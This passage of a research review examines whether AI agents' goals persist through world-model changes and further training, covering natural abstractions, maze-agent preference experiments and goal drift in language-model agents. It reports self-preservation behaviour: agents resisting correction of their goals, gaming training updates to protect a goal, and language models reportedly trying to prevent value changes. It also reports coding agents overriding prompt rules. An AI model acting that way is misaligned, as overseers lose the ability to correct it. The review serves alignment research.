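| Real coin | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Fake coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
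| No coin | Many | 0 | 0 |

Valuing any coin and valuing only real coins both give the right utility in every past case. The two goals lead to different choices if the agent finds a fake coin one move away and a real one five moves away. With γ = 0.9, the real coin is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An agent that values any coin takes the fake, which is worth 1 to it, while an agent that values only real coins goes for the real one. Any utility for fake coins between 0 and 1 fits the past cases equally well, and the agent will take the fake if that utility is above about 0.66.

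In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level were always different things, even though training never separated them. In this case, the old model had no state for fake coins, so the old goal did not specify a value for them. Neither extension changes the goal and neither is uniquely faithful to it, so it is unclear what keeping this goal stable would mean. Friedl and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's model has the same variables as the true environment.

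If 100 of the past coins had been fake and the experimenter had not noticed, the agent would have earned reward for those too. Its reward history would then fit the goal "any coin" better than "real coins", even if the experimenter wanted only real ones. More reward from the same experimenter would not correct this.

### What a value points to

Wentworth discusses the same difficulty for human values in *The Pointers Problem*. People value things such as trees and the happiness of strangers. These are latent variables in their world models, meaning that people infer them from what they see and hear rather than observing them directly. People want strangers to actually be happy, not just to seem happy. But a latent variable is part of a model and may not correspond to anything in the world. For example, someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear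 what would satisfy that wish.

An AI system that tries to serve values defined in terms of a person's world model may make wrong predictions if it uses that model. If it uses a better one, the variables that the person cares about may be undefined. Asking the person to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't solve the problem, because the system may learn to favour worlds in which atrocities go unreported.

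Solving the problem would require finding out which latent variables correspond to something in the world, and what that something is. Wentworth thinks some do. For example, "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even a mind with a very different model could recognise the pattern.

### Concepts that different models share

The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this point about trees, and it is the main reason to expect goals to survive better models. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth claims that the information about a system that matters far away from it usually fits into a summary much smaller than the system. He also claims that many kinds of minds and learning systems will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use. An agent that replaced its model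 would then usually find its old concepts in the new one. Wentworth points out that people went on calling the same things trees after microscopes showed them that wood is made of cells.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one model's concept must also be recoverable from another's. Their theorem applies to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Suppose the observations are two samples of metal scraped from the same coin, which is either gold or brass. A variable in Alice's model is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

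- **Mediation.** Given the variable's value, one sample provides no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either sample alone is enough to determine the variable's value.

The type of metal meets both conditions. The theorem guarantees that any latent variables Bob uses will determine the metal, as long as they also satisfy mediation. His variables must account for everything the two samples have in common, and each sample reveals the metal, so his variables must contain that information.

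Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use either sample as his latent variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each sample alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that the results still hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

If "real coin" means a coin made of gold, the theorem helps protect a goal stated in those terms. If it means a coin that the mint issued, the theorem gives no guarantee, because a gold forgery would produce the same samples and neither sample would show whether the coin was real.

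A natural latent does not always exist. The theorem also assumes that the two models make the same predictions about the observations, but an agent usually adopts a new model because its predictions differ from the old one's. The predictions don't have to match for every observation, so a concept can still carry over if the relevant ones stay the same. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the old concept is a function of the new variables, and the agent would still have to find that function.

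Commenters on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that different minds would converge so closely on the same abstractions. One argued that an abstraction can be useful without being unique, and cited competing schools within a science as evidence that several summaries can work equally well. Another argued that concepts depend on people's tasks and tools. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands track a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars, and Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding what the navigators meant.

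The same commenter gave an example of an ontology shift in law. American landowners traditionally owned everything above their land, until the aeroplane raised the question of whether they could forbid flights. The law narrowed the concept of ownership to allow for air travel. This outcome depended on what people wanted from both land and travel, and was not determined by the concept's old meaning. A third commenter expected the hypothesis to work better for "tree" than for "justice", which depends partly on human instincts and their evolutionary history.

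Wentworth replied that minds may well use different abstractions, but that natural ones are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. A rough indication is then enough to pick one out, which would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. Discreteness helps only if the candidate concepts differ on the examples, however. "Gold coin" and "coin that the mint issued" could be separate concepts and still agree on all 1,000 coins.

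The evidence for convergence is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell point to the speed at which babies learn words, what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and the success of merging networks. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists three proposed explanations for why different networks form similar representations: training favours simple solutions, larger networks can represent more of the same solutions, and few representations suit many tasks at once. But it notes that the extent of the convergence is still unclear.

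*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a score of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Trained models scored 0.612, but untrained ones with random parameters scored 0.864. Shared architecture can therefore produce a high score before a network has learned anything. The paper concludes that the models share a representation of their inputs but reason differently. The untrained models' high score weakens similarity scores as evidence for the hypothesis, though it does not show that trained models lack common concepts. The trained models also learned from human text, so what they share is weak evidence about an agent that learns from reward alone.

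*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from one mathematical account of those abstractions, based on redundant information. Finding similar representations in different networks would support the claim but would not confirm the mathematical account.

### Whether goals improve with their concepts

Even if the new model contains the old concept, the goal has to remain attached to it. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen by itself.

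Optimists point out that a network need not store a separate definition of its goal. It can compute its actions from high-level features of its world model, such as one that responds to cheese. If training improves that feature so that it also works in dim light and doesn't respond to yellow bricks, every later layer that uses it gets more accurate input. The agent then pursues cheese more accurately without relearning the goal.

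Sceptics reply that a better model makes a better goal possible without making the agent adopt it. Something still has to connect the goal to the right concept, and a richer model contains more concepts it could be connected to. Agents with the same concepts can also have different goals. A thief and a guard, for example, may have equally good models of the same vault but want different things. Finally, value estimates that the agent learned under its old model can become wrong when the model changes.

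Much of the disagreement depends on how the concept changes. The optimists' argument is plausible if the concept becomes more accurate and keeps its place in the network. But if it splits, as "coin" did, the layers that used the old feature might respond to real coins, fake ones, both or neither, and the argument does not determine which.

The follow-up on the maze network offers some indirect evidence for the sceptics, because the later layers did not adjust when the "up" channel stopped pointing to the cheese. However, that signal had become less reliable in unfamiliar mazes, whereas the dispute is about concepts that improve. A more direct test would improve an agent's world model while leaving the rest of the network fixed, then let the agent choose between things its old concept had treated as the same.

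## Whether learned goals last through further training

Further training can change any part of a network, including the layers that turn a concept such as "coin" into a choice of where to go. An agent could therefore lose its goal while its model of the world stayed accurate. Brown and Young looked for such changes. They trained agents to find one coloured shape, trained copies of them to find another, and then let them choose between pairs of objects.

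### Coloured shapes in a maze

Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid in which about a fifth of the cells were walls, and the layout changed every episode. The agent saw the whole maze as an image. It earned 1 for reaching the goal object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 for every other move. Episodes also ended after 200 moves.

The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, using a model-free policy-gradient method. They then trained copies of all 12 agents for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects. They left blue objects out of this second stage because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways, so the results would have mirrored those for red. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96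 with two.

The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. In training, the agents had seen only one object at a time, so they had never been rewarded for choosing one object over another.

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. If objects A and B have ratings V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

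P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object rated 400 points above another should win ten times out of eleven. Ratings can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so fitting them also tests whether an agent's preferences are consistent. Brown and Young fitted ratings to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across all 298 agents in the study, they correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Of these agents, 190 came from a second set of experiments that added unrewarded objects to the training mazes.

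### What the first goal leaves behind

To find out which features an agent valued, Brown and Young averaged its ratings over all the objects with a given colour or shape. Even after one stage, agents did not value both features of their goal equally, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Agents often kept values from the first stage of training through the second. One agent, trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after 3 million steps in which neither was rewarded. The same pattern appeared when Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in whether the first goal had a particular feature. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

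The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on red crosses alone. This is probably because an agent that already heads for red objects gets most of the available reward as soon as red crosses appear, so it gains little by learning about the shape. The training curves fit this explanation. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but for some agents it never dropped, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

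The order of training matters when two goals share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less when they were trained on crosses second rather than first. Reversing the order had no strong effect when the goals shared no features. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training sequence, so the averages across many sequences are more reliable than the result for any single sequence.

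### Predicting preferences with ten numbers

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a much simpler simulated learner:

1. The learner has ten latent variables, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. In the simplest version, an object's value v is the variable for its colour plus the variable for its shape.
2. If an object is alone in the maze, the learner reaches it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v).
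3. Simulated training repeatedly adjusts the variables in the direction that most increases the probability of reaching the goal. A bonus for randomness, with weight τ, stops the goal's value from growing forever. The value settles at 1/τ.
4. A second stage of training starts from the variables that the first stage produced.

The best fit to the real agents has a τ of about 0.7, so a goal's value settles at about 1.4, and the learner reaches the goal about 80% of the time. If all the variables start at zero and every feature is equally easy to learn, training to this point gives the following values:

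| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

In the third row, the first stage gives red and diamond 0.7 each. A red cross is therefore already worth 0.7 when the second stage starts, and that stage raises it to 1.4 by adding 0.35 each to red and cross. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage affects it. The learner now values a red diamond at 1.75 and a red cross at 1.4, so it prefers its first goal to the one it trained on last.

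Geometrically, the settings of the variables that give a goal a value of 1.4 form a flat surface, and training moves the learner to that surface by the shortest route, changing only what the new goal requires. If two goals have no features in common, their surfaces meet at right angles, and the order of training doesn't affect where the learner ends up. If they share a feature, the surfaces meet at another angle, and the order matters.

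The full method also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. In the fitted version, training on red crosses adds about twice as much value to crosses as to red. The method uses the same 57 fitted numbers for every agent, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters.

Brown and Young compared the method's predictions with the agents' choices, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of error:

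| Prediction method | Average error | Preferred object identified |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Same, but treating the stages as simultaneous | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | None |

Ratings fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092, so the method closes more than three quarters of the gap between guessing and the lowest error that ratings can achieve. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the method's accuracy falls to 79%, compared with 72% for the version that uses only the last stage. When Brown and Young fitted the method to one-stage agents alone, it still predicted the two-stage agents with an error of 0.185. The first stage clearly matters, but its position in the sequence explains little of the overall variation.

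The ten variables are part of the simulation, and Brown and Young did not look for them inside the networks. A chess rating predicts who will win without describing how either player thinks. Similarly, a network with a separate, complicated response to each object could produce the same ratings as one with a single compact goal. The simulated learner also has no maze, walls or moves. It predicts which object an agent will reach but not how the agent gets there, so its success is not evidence that the agent contains a compressed world model.

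### How goals survive without foresight

The simplest explanation for why the old goal persisted is that nothing in the second stage penalised it. An agent that trains on red crosses never encounters a blue diamond, so its attraction to blue diamonds never reduces its reward.

The network may also become worse at learning. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, describe loss of plasticity as a network gradually becoming less able to adapt to new tasks, until it does much worse than a freshly initialised one. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem in reinforcement learners, which can overfit to their earliest experience and then make poor use of later evidence. Periodically resetting part of the network improved their performance.

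A network that has lost its plasticity might keep an old goal only because it can no longer learn a new one. Brown and Young consider their results consistent with loss of plasticity, but their agents usually recovered quickly after a change of goal, so a general inability to learn is probably not the main cause. Loss of plasticity would also be an unreliable source of stability, because Wang and colleagues eliminated it in several tasks by storing past data and processing it with a transformer.

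The weak preference for crosses after training on red diamonds looks more like gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the training signal for others. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a network that sorts points into two classes. In one arrangement of the points, the network learned a boundary that depended on both horizontal and vertical position. After a slight shift let a straight line separate the classes, the network used only horizontal position. It already classified the points correctly, so they provided almost no gradient for learning anything else. Longer training and several standard remedies did not help.

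Reinforcement learning may also preserve old behaviour because it samples the model's own attempts and reinforces the successful ones. Suppose a language model solves problems by method A 60% of the time, method B 30% and method C 10%, and a new task accepts only B and C. The closest policy that always succeeds uses B 75% of the time and C 25%, which keeps the original 3:1 ratio between them. Reinforcement learning tends towards such a policy, while supervised training on examples that all use C would move the model much further from its original behaviour.

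*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier knowledge and abilities much better than supervised training that reached similar performance on the new task. Models forgot more the further their policy had moved, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the new task. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The experiments measured abilities rather than goals, but reinforcement learning could also preserve a goal if the model can learn the new task without giving it up.

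None of these explanations requires the agent to predict anything. The cheese-following rule from the grid room could survive further training in any of these ways.

### Preserving a goal on purpose

An agent might also act to protect its goal, which does require a world model that includes the agent itself. The usual argument comes from Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes goal preservation as a common candidate for a convergent instrumental goal, one that helps with a very wide range of other goals.

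In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the argument holds. In their model, the agent chooses an action and its next utility function at each step. In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function to one that always equals 1.

Suppose a win is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent wins 60% of its games, or 10% if it stops caring about chess. The total value it expects then depends on how it evaluates the future:

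| How the agent evaluates the future | Keeps its goal | Uses the bug |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| By its current one, assuming it will play as before | 6 | 6 |
| By its current one, predicting how its play will change | 6 | 1 |

The first agent changes its goal, the second is indifferent and might change it by accident, and only the third has a reason to keep it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent of the third kind starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by the original utility function. The agent could still rewrite its code to run faster. The theorem does not rule out tampering with the program that reports wins, and if the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct it.

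*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions for the result. The agent must use a model to evaluate possible futures by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how a modification would affect its future policy, and the utility function must not favour modification. Model-free agents fail the first condition, and Q-learning fails the second.

The theorem covers changes that an agent makes to itself, but training changes the agent from outside. To protect its goal from training, an agent would have to know that its behaviour affects the updates. For example, an agent that wants diamonds might predict that training on crosses will weaken this goal, and so fetch crosses reliably from the start to keep the updates small. Brown and Young's agents could hardly have done this, because they observed only a picture of the current maze. Language models have much more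 information about training, and Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, cite evidence that such models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to.

A very accurate world model may not be the most important requirement. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the analysis to agents that have limited knowledge or do not always choose the best action. Limited knowledge did not lead to later misalignment, but imperfect choices could make the agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially as it modified itself. An agent that sometimes chooses badly can choose a worse successor, which then makes even worse choices.

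Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. A critic replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. According to the critic, Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it now won't be.

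The disagreement is largely about whether having a goal includes judging the future by it. The third chess player does this by definition, and one of the paper's defenders accepts that an AI system might be built or trained to do the same. The objection is that rationality alone doesn't guarantee it. An observer would therefore need evidence of how a particular agent evaluates its future before expecting it to defend its goal.

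An agent that wants to keep its goal might still lose it by learning. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) contrasts a goal stored separately, as an explicit utility function, with human values, which seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Learning new facts could unintentionally shift a goal spread out in this way, but need not affect one stored separately. Forethought suggests consulting a fresh copy of the original system on important decisions, or taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences. A vote would remove random drift, but it would not help if the same experience changed most of the copies in the same way.

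### Drift while the weights stay fixed

Language-model agents often receive their goal in a system prompt, a set of instructions at the start of their context (the text they work from). During a long task, the context grows while the network's weights stay the same. Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from the prompt's goal "goal drift". This drift shows how firmly an agent follows an instruction, but not whether a goal in its weights would survive more training.

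Arike and colleagues measured drift in a simulated investment firm. They prompted the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and used news and emails to push it towards the opposite goal. One drift score measured how far the share of money that the agent put into suitable companies fell below its share in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

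All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, with an instruction to ignore everything else, significantly reduced the drift in every case.

In a harder test, the agent was prompted to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong companies in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). Agents were generally worse at selling their old investments than at choosing new ones.

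When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past responses with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests the agents were copying patterns from their own history, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

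In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models from 2025, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted inherited drift. In the version with a temporary goal, most models that took over invested new money correctly but failed to sell what the earlier agent had bought. Inherited drift was weaker in a second environment, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room queue, so the effect depends on the task.

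An agent's history can also keep it pursuing a goal that is no longer in its instructions. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet usually did so when it reasoned before acting.

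In other cases, drift seems to reflect preferences the model already had. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and 12 tasks, with comments in the code that opposed the rule. One rule was to skip a security check to save time. GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth task it was adding the check in every run. When the rule required the check and the comments favored speed, it showed little drift.

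The models did not always drift towards security or privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule to anonymise user records when comments argued that the full data would be more useful. But GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did drift that way, and their drift tended to increase as the comments accumulated. In those cases, a preference that was probably already in the weights overrode the instruction in the prompt, so a trained preference can persist in the same run in which an assigned goal drifts.
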